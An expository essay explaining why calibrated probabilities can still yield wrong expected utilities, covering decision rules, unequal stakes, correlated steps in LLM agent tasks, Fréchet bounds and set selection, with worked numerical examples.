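# Why calibrated predictions do not guarantee calibrated utilities computed from them

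## What calibration guarantees about a prediction

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance of rain, on 60% of the days for which she announced 60%, and so on for every probability she uses. Statisticians and meteorologists have studied calibration for decades, and machine-learning researchers now routinely check for it in systems that attach probabilities to their answers.

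People usually want a probability to calculate or decide something else. They multiply the chances that the parts of a plan will succeed, average several forecasts, compare an estimate with a threshold, or pick the option with the highest estimated value. The result can be badly wrong even if every probability used was calibrated. Understanding why requires knowing exactly what calibration guarantees, which is a good deal for a single yes-or-no event.

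### Forecasts and frequencies

A predictor is any rule that takes information about a case and returns a probability for an event. It may be a computer model that uses temperature and air pressure, a human forecaster, or a look-up table. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a number that presumably came from records of women with a particular genetic mutation. Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that doctors who sorted their patients into different categories might have given her a different number.

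Write $y=1$ if the event happens and $y=0$ if it does not, and let $p$ be the predictor's probability. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define a predictor as perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it ever returns,

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p = v] = v.$$

Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. Ada, a forecaster, announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. Ben studies the weather map and announces 10% on 60 of the days, 6 of which are wet, and 60% on the other 40, 24 of which are wet. Both forecasters are calibrated. On 40 mornings Ben says 60% while Ada says 30%, but their forecasts don't contradict each other, because each gives the fraction of wet days in a different group of days.

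Real forecasters are not perfectly calibrated, and the usual measure of their miscalibration is the expected calibration error, $\mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathbb{E}[y\mid p]-p\big|$, which is the absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency, averaged over all cases. Suppose Carla forecasts a 20% chance of rain on 60 days, of which 15 are wet (25%), and a 50% chance on 40 days, of which 15 are wet (37.5%). Her expected calibration error is $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.125=0.08$.

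A tiny change in predictions can change the measure greatly. Gopalan and Hu imagine two equally common cases, one in which the event never happens and one in which it always does. A predictor that returns 1/2 for both has an error of zero. If its outputs change to 0.499 and 0.501 respectively, the error jumps to 0.499 because the two cases no longer share a prediction. Analysts often sort predictions into bins to avoid this, but in the same example the binned error is either zero or almost 1/2, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, adds that no choice of bins can both average away the sampling noise and keep enough detail to locate the miscalibration. Both small and large reported errors are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

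### Acting on a single forecast

Utility measures how much a person values an outcome. Expected utility is the average utility, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. Höltgen's example is whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one has utility 0 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry; leaving it at home has utility −3 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. With a rain probability of $p$, the expected utility is $p-1$ with the umbrella and $-3p$ without it, so carrying it is better when $p$ exceeds 0.25.

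Someone who follows this rule with Ada's forecasts carries the umbrella every day. Someone who follows it with Ben's carries it on 40 days.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days | Wet days | Choice | Expected utility per day | Average utility obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 100 | 30 | umbrella | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Ben | 10% | 60 | 6 | no umbrella | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Ben | 60% | 40 | 24 | umbrella | −0.4 | −0.4 |

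The last two columns agree, and a short proof shows that they must. Let $a(v)$ be the action that a person takes on hearing the probability $v$, and let $u(a,y)$ be the utility of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. Among the cases with forecast $v$, calibration means that the event happens in a fraction $v$ of them. The average utility obtained in those cases is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a(v),y)\mid p=v] = v\,u(a(v),1)+(1-v)\,u(a(v),0),$$

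and the right-hand side is exactly the expected utility that the person worked out from the forecast. Averaging over all the values of $v$ gives the same equality for the whole run of cases.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call this property "no surprises" and pair it with "no regrets", which follows from the same equation. If $a(v)$ is the action with the highest expected utility at $v$, it also has the highest actual average utility among the cases with that forecast, so no other way of turning the forecast into an action does better. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that if taking the forecast at face value is the best policy in every decision problem, the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

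The proof assumes that the utility depends only on the action and on whether the event happens, and that the person chooses by the forecast alone. Jessica Hullman (2024), writing on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, objects that the second assumption rarely fits the settings where experts use predictive models, since a doctor is there partly because she may know something about the patient that the model does not. Suppose that a listener of Ada's has a barometer and can tell Ben's 60 drier days from the other 40. He leaves his umbrella at home on the 60. If he values that choice with Ada's 30%, he expects a utility of −0.9 per day, or −54 in all, but he gets −18. Ada is as calibrated as before, but his choices now depend on information that her probabilities lack, so the expected and obtained utilities differ. He does better than expected here, but in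 other cases the obtained utility could be lower than expected.

Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) show in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that many definitions of calibration are equivalent for a yes-or-no event but differ when there are more than two possible outcomes. In one of their examples, a forecast gives three outcomes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, but their true frequencies are 40%, 50% and 10%. The forecast passes the popular check on the top prediction, because the first outcome occurs 40% of the time, as stated. But anyone who earns 1 from the second outcome expects 0.3 and gets 0.5 on average. The proof above still holds if the whole list of probabilities is calibrated, meaning that among all cases with the same list, the outcomes occur with the listed frequencies. According to Simeone, checking this directly is impractical beyond a few outcomes, so researchers have looked for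 weaker conditions that are still sufficient.

### Calibrated and nearly useless

Ada's listeners end the 100 days with a total utility of −70, and Ben's with −34. Both totals match what the listeners expected. Ada's forecast is just the base rate, the overall frequency of rain, which anyone could look up. Her listeners can use it to work out that always carrying an umbrella (−70) is better than never carrying one (−90), but not to tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

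Ben's forecasts have a property that Ada's lack, often called sharpness, which is the degree to which forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it is not. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, depends on both calibration and sharpness. Ada scores 0.21 and Ben scores 0.15, where lower is better. Neither has any calibration error, so the whole difference comes from sharpness.

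A slightly miscalibrated predictor can be more useful than a perfectly calibrated one that gives less information. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two predictors in a place where it rains half the time. One always returns 50%. The other returns 0% or 100% on 99 days in 100 and is right every time. On the remaining days it returns 49% or 51%, but it rains 51% of the time when it returns 49%, and 49% of the time when it returns 51%. The second predictor is slightly miscalibrated, yet acting on it gives at least as high an expected utility as acting on the constant 50% in every decision problem. Even between two perfectly calibrated predictors, the better choice can depend on the user. The statistician David Blackwell's ordering from the 1950s ranks one predictor above another only if it is at least as good for every decision, and many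 pairs have no ranking.

So calibration means only that the stated numbers can be taken at face value on average. This narrow meaning is useful for the rest of the argument, which is about valuations that turn out false. Ada's valuations turn out true, although they are poor for planning a picnic.

### Adding up many events

Most plans involve many events, and the stakes differ from one to the next. Höltgen gives a condition under which the total utility still comes out as predicted. The condition uses a notion of calibration on a set: forecasts $p_1,\dots,p_d$ are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that happen. Let event $i$ bring utility $u_i(1)$ if it happens and $u_i(0)$ if it does not. Suppose that, for each utility value, the forecasts are calibrated on the set of events that bring this value by happening, and also on the set of events that bring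 it by not happening. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big[y_i u_i(1)+(1-y_i)u_i(0)\big]=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big[p_i u_i(1)+(1-p_i)u_i(0)\big].$$

The left side is the total utility obtained, and the right side is the total expected. We can prove that they are equal by grouping the terms on the left by utility value. The total obtained is then the sum of each value times the number of times it was received, and calibration on the sets ensures that the forecasts predict those numbers correctly. If calibration is only approximate, or the utilities within each set are only roughly equal, the total is approximately correct.

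Without the condition about equal utilities, the expected utility computed from calibrated forecasts can be wrong. Suppose a farmer relies on Ada's forecasts, and rain costs him 3 on each of 80 ordinary days and 30 on each of 20 harvest days. If Ada gives a 30% chance of rain every day, he expects to lose $0.3\times(80\times3+20\times30)=252$. If it rains on 30 days and 12 of them fall in the harvest, he loses $18\times3+12\times30=414$. Ada is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 30% of the days she gave 30%, but her forecasts for the harvest days add up to 6 wet days and there were 12. The umbrella carrier avoids this problem because his stakes change only when the forecast crosses 0.25, so ordinary calibration already covers the sets of days that matter to him.

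Comparing two policies requires the condition to hold for each of them. The one with the higher expected total then also has the higher actual total. But $d$ yes-or-no choices give $2^d$ possible policies, and Höltgen observes that a guarantee covering all of them would require a forecast of 1 for every event that happens and 0 for every event that doesn't.

We can only infer by induction whether forecasts will be calibrated on a future set, and Höltgen gives a bound on how misleading a track record can be. If forecasts in some large population are off by 0.2 on average, at most about 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 will show an average error below 0.05. The bound is useful only to the extent that the track record resembles a random draw from the population that includes the future cases.

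Sums are the easy case because a total depends on how many events of each kind happen and on nothing else. It does not matter which ones happen, or whether they happen together. A weekend shows the difference. Suppose that Saturday and Sunday each have a 30% chance of rain. Each 30% is a marginal prediction, a probability for one outcome taken alone. A joint prediction gives a probability for every combination of the two days, and many joint predictions fit the same marginals:

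| | Both days wet | Exactly one wet | Both dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days unrelated | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| One front decides both days | 30% | 0% | 70% |

The expected number of wet days is 0.6 in either row, so a person who loses 3 per wet day expects to lose 1.8 and does not need the joint prediction. Someone who loses only if the whole weekend is wet does need it, because her risk is 9% in one row and 30% in the other. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, illustrate this with a coin. One agent believes that it lands tails a third of the time, independently on each toss. Another believes there is a 2/3 probability that it always lands heads and a 1/3 probability that it always lands tails. Both give a probability of 1/3 to tails on the next toss, but the first agent's probability of ten tails in a row is $1/3^{10}$, about one in 59,000, while the second's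 is still 1/3. No check on single-toss forecasts can distinguish the two agents, and Wen and colleagues note that most work on supervised learning, the training of models on labelled examples, has concentrated on such single forecasts.

### Curved functions and calibrated utilities

The average of $X+Y$ is the average of $X$ plus the average of $Y$, however the two are related. For a curved function $f$, however, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ generally differs from $f(\mathbb{E}[X])$. By Jensen's inequality, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]\ge f(\mathbb{E}[X])$ if $f$ curves upward (is convex), and the inequality reverses if $f$ curves downward.

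Suppose a storm brings either no rain or 40 mm, with equal probability, and flood damage equals the square of the rainfall. A forecaster who predicts the mean of 20 mm before every such storm is exactly right on average. Putting her prediction into the damage formula gives 400, but the actual damage averages 800, because it is 0 half the time and 1,600 the other half.

Curvature caused no error in the umbrella example because the outcome is either 0 or 1, and any function of such an outcome is linear in it: $u(a,y)=u(a,0)+y\,[u(a,1)-u(a,0)]$. This no longer protects a calculation that applies a nonlinear function to the forecasts themselves or combines several of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, warns that the expectation of a product is not in general the product of the expectations, so the overall chance of success computed from individually calibrated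 steps can be miscalibrated.

A derived utility is a value computed from one or more predictions, such as the umbrella carrier's −0.3 or the flood planner's 400. It is calibrated if it equals the average utility obtained in the cases where that value was predicted. This is the definition of calibration with a utility in place of a probability. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, write the condition for a utility predictor $g$ as $\mathbb{E}[u\mid g]=g$, where $u$ is the utility actually obtained. To measure departures from it, they multiply the gap between average predicted and average obtained utility in each interval of predicted utility by the share of cases in that interval, and report the largest result.

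By this test, Ben's listeners have calibrated utilities, −0.3 on one group of days and −0.4 on the other. The farmer's utilities are not calibrated, because he predicted −0.9 for each ordinary day but got −0.675 on average, and predicted −9 for each harvest day but got −18.

Estimated utilities can add up to the correct total without being calibrated. Suppose a manager values ten projects at 100 each and ten others at 20 each, and every project returns 60. Her total of 1,200 is exactly right, but if she can afford only ten projects and picks the ones she valued at 100, she collects 600 instead of the 1,000 she expected. If she had valued all twenty at 60, her utilities would have been calibrated, and she would have had no reason to prefer one project to another.

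## Why the product of calibrated probabilities can be wrong

Many plans succeed only if every step does, and people usually estimate a plan's chance of success by multiplying the steps' probabilities. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of an AI agent that runs inside a business, gives a typical example: if each step of a ten-step task succeeds with probability 0.95, the task succeeds about 60% of the time, because $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$. This product rule assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) write in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that every reliability argument they know of for multi-agent systems multiplies probabilities this way, and that people often state the independence assumption but rarely test it.

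Multiplying the steps' probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, which calibration does not guarantee. Calibration constrains each step's probability separately, but the chance that all the steps succeed also depends on how they vary together. In the same way, the chance of a completely wet weekend depends on how often rain on Saturday is followed by rain on Sunday.

### Two steps and one coin

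*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives a short counterexample. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task step by step. In the example, the agent always takes two steps, and the task succeeds only if both steps do. Both steps succeed if a single fair coin flip lands heads, and both fail if it lands tails. An agent that reports a confidence of 1/2 at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product of its confidences is 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time because the same flip decides both steps.

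If the second step instead succeeds on tails, each step still succeeds half the time, the confidences are still calibrated, and their product is still 1/4. But one of the two steps always fails, so the task never succeeds.

Suppose a task has two steps, each with a calibrated 50% chance of success, and completing both is worth 100. Multiplying the probabilities values each attempt at 25. But if the steps always succeed or fail together, the average is 50, and if exactly one step succeeds on every attempt, the average is 0. Checking each step separately can't reveal the problem, because each succeeds half the time in both cases. The product could even be calibrated by luck. If half of the agent's tasks were of the first kind and half of the second, a quarter of all tasks would succeed, as predicted, although the prediction would be wrong for each kind.

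### Correlation between two outcomes

Let $Y_1$ be 1 if the first step succeeds and 0 if it fails, let $Y_2$ do the same for the second step, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their average success rates. The product $Y_1Y_2$ is 1 only when both succeed, so the chance of that is $\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2]$. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which gives

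$$\Pr(Y_1=1,Y_2=1)=p_1p_2+\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2).$$

The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Therefore

$$\Pr(Y_1=1,Y_2=1)=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In the coin example both standard deviations are 1/2. A correlation of 1 gives $1/4+1/4=1/2$, and a correlation of −1 gives $1/4-1/4=0$.

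Calibrating the steps can give us $p_1$ and $p_2$ but not the correlation $\rho$. The product $p_1 p_2$ is too low if $\rho$ is positive and too high if it is negative. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a version for chains of any length, in which the error is a weighted sum of covariances between each step's success and the joint success of all later steps. If none of these covariances is negative, the product rule never overstates the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

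Positive correlation between steps has several ordinary causes. One is a shared influence, such as an ambiguous instruction that makes every step harder. Another is that an early error damages later work. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies a system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the technique behind each attack. If the first step classifies an attack as harmless, the second cannot identify the technique. Li also proves that the design of the labels can create correlation. When the first step's category determines the list from which the second step must choose, a wrong category makes a wrong choice almost certain, even if the two models have learned nothing in common.

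The two probabilities limit how strong the correlation can be. Suppose one step succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. They can't both succeed more than 60% of the time, which is 0.06 above the product of their probabilities, 0.54. Dividing 0.06 by the product of their standard deviations, 0.147, gives a maximum correlation of about 0.41. A correlation of 0.4 is therefore nearly the maximum for these two steps, though it would be moderate for two steps with equal success rates.

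### The limits that marginal probabilities set

The smallest and largest chances that two events both happen, given only their marginal probabilities, are the Fréchet bounds, which the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived explicitly in 1935 from ideas in George Boole's work:

$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2-1)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(p_1,p_2).$$

For $n$ events the bounds become

$$\max\Big(0,\;\sum_{i=1}^n p_i-(n-1)\Big)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{all})\;\le\;\min_i p_i.$$

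The upper bound holds because the events can't all happen together more often than the least likely of them happens. For the lower bound, event $i$ fails with probability $1-p_i$. The chance that at least one event fails is at most the sum of these failure probabilities, with equality when no two events ever fail together. Subtracting the sum from 1 gives the left-hand side.

Neither bound can be improved without more information, because each is exact under some pattern of dependence. For the upper bound, suppose event $i$ happens when a single uniformly random number between 0 and 1 is at most $p_i$. All the events then happen whenever the least likely one does. For the lower bound, suppose instead that each event fails when the number lands in its own stretch of length $1-p_i$, with the stretches laid end to end from 0 and wrapping around if they pass 1. If their lengths add up to less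 than 1, the chance that all the events happen is the length left uncovered. Otherwise the stretches cover the whole interval, and the events never all happen together. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) uses a similar picture of stacked intervals to find the best possible bounds on the chance that at least $k$ of $n$ events happen.

For the ten-step task with 0.95 per step, the bounds on the probability that every step succeeds are 0.50 and 0.95, and the product is 0.60. For 20 events at 0.9 each, the bounds are 0 and 0.9, and the product is 0.12. The lower bound is often useless because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, it is zero whenever the average probability is at most $1-1/n$. It is zero, for example, for four components that each work 75% of the time. Requiring fewer of the events to happen raises the lower bound. By Salako's formula, the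 chance that at least 18 of the 20 events happen is between 1/3 and 1.

If failures are rare, the product of the success probabilities lies close to the lower bound on the chance that every step succeeds, so it can be much too low but only slightly too high. Suppose three steps each fail one time in 30. The product rule gives a 9.7% chance that at least one fails. The true chance can't exceed 10%, but it is only 3.3% if the failures always coincide. The possible error is much more lopsided when the product rule is used to estimate the chance that unlikely events occur together. If two events each have a chance of one in a thousand, the rule gives a joint chance of one in a million, but the true chance is one in a thousand if they always coincide.

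With more than two events, measuring the correlation of every pair doesn't settle the matter. Li constructs two chains of three steps. In both chains every step succeeds half the time and any two given steps fail together 27% of the time, a correlation of 0.08. The chains differ in how many steps fail at once:

| | No step fails | One fails | Two fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chain | 27% | 0% | 69% | 4% |
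| Second chain | 4% | 69% | 0% | 27% |

The chain succeeds 27% of the time in one case and 4% in the other, but the product rule gives 12.5% for both. Li shows that extending the two-event formula to three or more steps, by adding the steps' failure probabilities and subtracting the overlap of every pair, can underestimate the risk. If three steps always fail together, 10% of the time, their failure probabilities add up to 30% and so do the three overlaps, so the estimated risk is zero. Subtracting only enough overlaps to link all the steps, here two of the three, never underestimates the risk, and in this example it gives the correct 10%.

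Even finding that no two events are correlated doesn't justify the product. Toss two fair coins, and consider three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins land differently. Any two of these are independent, and the product rule gives 1/8 for all three, but they can never all happen. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, work out the lowest possible chance that all of $n$ events happen if every pair is independent. With the probabilities sorted so that $p_1$ is the smallest, it is

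$$\max\Big(0,\;p_1\Big[\sum_{i=2}^n p_i-(n-2)\Big]\Big).$$

For the ten-step task, knowing that all 45 pairs of steps are independent raises the guaranteed minimum probability of success only from 0.50 to 0.52, well below the product of 0.60.

### Twenty parts from one batch

Shared uncertainty about a quantity that affects many events makes those events dependent, even if none of them influences another. Suppose a factory makes parts in batches of 20. In half of the batches, every part works. In the other half, the machine is slightly out of adjustment, and each part works with probability 0.8, independently of the others in that batch. An inspector who can't tell the two kinds of batch apart gives every part a 0.9 chance of working. She is calibrated, since 90% of all parts work.

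A customer needs all 20 parts to work. The product rule gives $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$. The true chance is

$$\tfrac12\times1^{20}+\tfrac12\times0.8^{20}\approx0.500+0.006=0.506.$$

The chance of at least one faulty part is therefore 0.49, but the product rule gives 0.88. If a complete working set is worth 1,000, the customer expects an average of 122 per batch when the average is actually 506, so he would turn down a batch offered at 300 that he should buy. The expected number of working parts is 18 under either calculation, so someone who pays by the part would not notice the error.

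The discrepancy starts small and grows with the number of parts:

| Parts from one batch | Product rule | Actual chance that all work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.820 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.554 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.506 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.500 |

The correlation between two parts of the same batch is only 1/9, which would be easy to miss in a modest sample, but it applies to all 190 pairs. The product of the parts' probabilities keeps shrinking with every added part, while the true chance that all of them are good can't fall below 50%, because half of the batches are flawless.

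The product rule underestimates the chance that all $n$ parts work whenever the batch's success rate $\theta$ is uncertain, not only with these particular numbers. If the parts are independent given $\theta$, that chance is $\mathbb{E}[\theta^n]$, but the product rule gives $(\mathbb{E}[\theta])^n$. Because $\theta^n$ is a convex function of $\theta$, Jensen's inequality implies that the first is at least as large as the second. Engineers who study reactor accidents meet the same inequality when identical components share an uncertain failure rate.

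For other questions about the same batch, assuming independence can give a probability that is too high. If the customer needs only 18 working parts, multiplying and adding up the cases as if the parts were independent gives 0.68, but the true chance is 0.60. The shared uncertainty makes both perfect batches and batches with many faults more common than the product rule predicts.

### When multiplying is exact

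The chain rule of probability holds for any events, however dependent. Let $R$ be the chance that all $T$ steps succeed, and let $q_k$ be the chance that step $k$ succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. Then

$$R=q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_T.$$

In the batch example, the first factor is 0.9. If the first part works, the chance that the batch is flawless rises from 1/2 to 5/9, and the second part's chance of working rises to 0.911. The third factor is 0.922 and the tenth is 0.976. After 19 successes, the batch is almost certainly flawless, and the twentieth factor is 0.997. The 20 factors multiply to 0.506, and the inspector got the wrong answer by using 0.9 for all of them.

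Li proves the corresponding result for guarantees, which are upper limits on error rates. If step $k$ fails at most a fraction $\alpha_k$ of the time *when all earlier steps have succeeded*, the chain succeeds with probability at least $\prod_k(1-\alpha_k)$. If the limits hold only on average over all cases, the best available guarantee is a success probability of at least $1-\sum_k\alpha_k$. The usual methods of setting such limits ensure only that they hold on average.

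Reported confidences add a complication, because they can change from one run to the next. Let $c_1,\dots,c_T$ be the confidences reported for the steps of one run. Their product is right for every such list if each confidence satisfies

$$c_k=\Pr(Y_k=1\mid c_1,\dots,c_T,\;Y_1=\dots=Y_{k-1}=1),$$

that is, if each one equals the success probability given all the confidences and all the earlier successes. The proof is the chain rule applied to the runs that share the same list. The product is then calibrated too, because any group of runs with the product $r$ consists of lists that each succeed with probability $r$. The errors of different factors could also cancel and leave the full product right by accident. But if the product of the first $k$ confidences has to be right for every $k$, given the whole list, cancellation is impossible and the condition is necessary as well.

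The condition includes all the confidences, even the later ones, because a later confidence can give information about an earlier step. In the example where one coin decides both steps in the same way, suppose the agent can see the coin before its second step. It reports 1/2 for the first step, and then 1 if the coin shows heads and 0 if it shows tails. Both confidences are calibrated, and the second is always correct. In the runs with heads, the product is 1/2, but all of those runs succeed.

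Better information about the common cause reduces the error. Suppose an inspector has a test that identifies the kind of batch correctly 75% of the time. She assigns each part a probability of 0.95 if its batch passes and 0.85 if it fails, and both figures are calibrated. A second inspector can measure the machine's adjustment directly.

| What the inspector knows | Confidence in each part | Share of batches | Product for 20 parts | Actual chance that all work |
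|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the batch | 0.90 | all | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Test passed | 0.95 | half | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Test failed | 0.85 | half | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Machine in adjustment | 1.00 | half | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Machine out of adjustment | 0.80 | half | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All of these inspectors are calibrated on individual parts. Only the one who knows the batch's true rate can safely multiply her probabilities, because once she knows the rate, she learns nothing more about the next part from the others.

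### Measuring the error

Someone who has records of many complete runs can measure how far the product rule goes wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives an exact formula for the difference between $R$ and the product of the steps' average success rates $p_1,\dots,p_T$. For three steps, we can turn $p_1p_2p_3$ into $q_1q_2q_3$ by replacing one factor at a time. The first factors are equal, since no step comes before the first, so

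$$R-p_1p_2p_3=q_1(q_2-p_2)p_3+q_1q_2(q_3-p_3).$$

The general version has one such term for each step after the first:

$$R-\prod_{t=1}^T p_t=\sum_{k=2}^{T}\Big(\prod_{t<k}q_t\Big)(q_k-p_k)\Big(\prod_{t>k}p_t\Big).$$

The factors in large brackets are products of probabilities, so they can't exceed 1. The size of the error is therefore at most $\sum_{k=2}^T|q_k-p_k|$.

The gap $q_k-p_k$ is the amount by which earlier success changes the prospects of step $k$. To compute it, treat "all the steps before $k$ succeeded" as a single event, whose probability is $R_{k-1}$, and apply the two-event formula to this event and step $k$. Dividing the result by $R_{k-1}$ gives

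$$q_k=p_k+\rho_k\,\sigma_k\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}}-1}.$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of step $k$'s outcome, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between success at step $k$ and success at all the earlier steps together. For the second part of a batch, the added term is $\tfrac19\times0.3\times\tfrac13\approx0.011$, which is the rise from 0.9 to 0.911 found above.

The bound gets looser as the chain gets longer. The square root grows as $R_{k-1}$ falls, so the same correlation produces a larger gap at late steps than at early ones. The bound also adds up all the gaps at full weight, while the exact formula shrinks each of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* works through a case with 20 steps and a success rate of about 0.9 per step. There, a constant correlation of about 0.13 pushes the bound above 1, which makes it uninformative because an error in a probability is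 always below 1. The batches behave similarly. For two parts the bound is 0.011 and the actual error is 0.010, for ten parts they are 0.43 and 0.20, and for 20 parts they are 1.34 and 0.38. The exact formula remains correct at any length, but it requires knowing every $q_k$.

All of this concerns the product of the average success rates. People usually multiply the confidences that were reported in a particular run, and these may differ from the averages. The paper separates the two errors by adding and subtracting the product of averages:

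$$\prod_t c_t-R=\Big(\prod_t c_t-\prod_t p_t\Big)-\Big(R-\prod_t p_t\Big).$$

The first bracket is the gap between the reported confidences and the step averages, and the second is the error due to dependence among the outcomes. Positive dependence makes the second bracket positive, which pulls the product below the true chance. Positive dependence alone therefore can't explain a product that greatly overstates the chance of success, and the reported confidences are the likely cause. Small amounts of overconfidence also compound across steps. If 20 independent steps each succeed 90% of the time and the agent reports 0.95 for each, the product is 0.36 instead of 0.12. In one of the paper's experiments, the first bracket was about ten times as large as the second.

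The first bracket need not be zero when the confidences are calibrated. Calibration makes each step's confidence equal to $p_t$ on average over many runs, but the average of a product is not the product of the averages. For the inspector with the imperfect test, the products are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, while the product of the averages is 0.12. Her first bracket therefore averages 0.08 and her second is 0.38, so the product falls short by 0.31 (the figures are rounded). For the inspector who measures the machine, the first bracket also averages 0.38, and the errors cancel exactly because her confidences rise and fall together in the same way as the outcomes do.

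The paper also bounds the average error of the reported product by adding a second sum, which reflects the dependence among the confidences themselves, to the sum in the earlier bound. But a product with a small average error can still be miscalibrated. If an agent reports a product of 0.3 on half of its runs, which succeed 50% of the time, and 0.5 on the other half, which succeed 30% of the time, its average error is zero. Someone who chose the runs with the higher product would then get the ones less likely to succeed. The paper's open problems include finding a condition that would guarantee calibration of the product itself without an explicit model of the dependence.

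### Changing what counts as success

The formulas so far assume that one failed step ruins the whole chain. An agent that can retry a step or notice its own mistake doesn't fit this assumption. One remedy is to build the repairs into each step's probability. In the model of *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a checker catches an error with probability $c$ and fixes a caught error with probability $r$. It also flags a correct step with probability $f$ and then spoils it with probability $b$. A step that succeeds with probability $p$ before the check succeeds after it with probability

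$$p'=p(1-fb)+(1-p)cr.$$

The check helps only if $(1-p)cr$ exceeds $pfb$. With $p=0.95$, $c=0.8$, $r=0.75$, $f=0.05$ and $b=0.2$, the check raises the step's reliability to 0.97 and that of a ten-step task from 0.60 to 0.74. But the 0.74 is also a product, so it requires the repaired steps to be independent, and they are not if the checker overlooks the same kind of error every time.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* raises a more radical objection to its own counterexample, which is that success could be defined differently. A step could count as successful if the task can still be completed after it, whether or not the step reached its own goal. A mistake that the agent can undo would then not be a failure, but a step that reaches its goal and guarantees that the next one fails would be. With this label, the task succeeds exactly when every step does, by definition. The second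 version of the coin example is then no longer a counterexample. Its first step always counts as a failure, because the second step is bound to fail even when the first reaches its goal. A confidence of 1/2 in the first step is therefore no longer calibrated, and the calibrated confidence, 0, gives the correct product.

The new label does not fix the first version unless the confidences change too. When both steps depend on the same side of the coin, each still counts as successful half the time, and two calibrated confidences of 1/2 still multiply to 1/4. The product becomes exact if the second confidence is the chance that the task can still be completed *given that it could be completed after the first step*, which here is 1. The objection therefore holds if we change both the label and what the confidences measure, because the product then follows the chain rule.

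But nobody can observe the new label while the agent is working. Whether a file opened at step 3 has made the task impossible may become clear only at step 12, or never, if the agent fails for another reason. Estimating the label at each step amounts to estimating the chance that the whole task will succeed, which is what multiplying the step probabilities was meant to calculate. The original label can often be checked on the spot, because it depends only on whether a step reached its own goal, but multiplying the resulting averages can give the wrong chance of success for the task.

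Completed runs provide data for estimating the conditional probabilities, but they provide less of it for later steps, because only runs that succeeded at every earlier step are informative about step $k$. If each step succeeds 90% of the time given that the earlier ones did, only about 135 of 1,000 recorded runs reach the twentieth step without a failure.

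## Choosing a set in which at least one member must succeed

A chain of steps fails if any step fails, but in many other choices a single success is enough. *Picking Winners* (Hunter, Saini and Zaman, 2017) studies investors in start-up companies, who lose money on most companies but can profit overall if one of them goes public or finds a buyer. Likewise, a drug company can profit overall from one successful drug, and a film studio from one blockbuster.

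Suppose that candidate $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one member of a set $S$ succeeds is

$$1-\prod_{i\in S}(1-p_i),$$

because the product is the chance that they all fail. The best set of $k$ candidates is then easy to find. Replacing a member with a more probable candidate shrinks one factor and leaves the others alone, so the best set consists of the $k$ candidates with the highest probabilities. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Scenario Coverage for Failure-Aware First-Hit Batch Inverse Design*, give two conditions for this rule: the probabilities must be calibrated, and the successes must be independent given the data so far.

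Calibrated success probabilities for individual attempts leave a wide range of possible values for the chance that at least one succeeds. For example, if two attempts have success probabilities of 0.30 and 0.80, the formulas in *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) give a chance of at least one success of 0.80 if the weaker attempt succeeds only when the stronger one does, 0.86 if the attempts are independent, and 1 if their successes overlap as little as possible.

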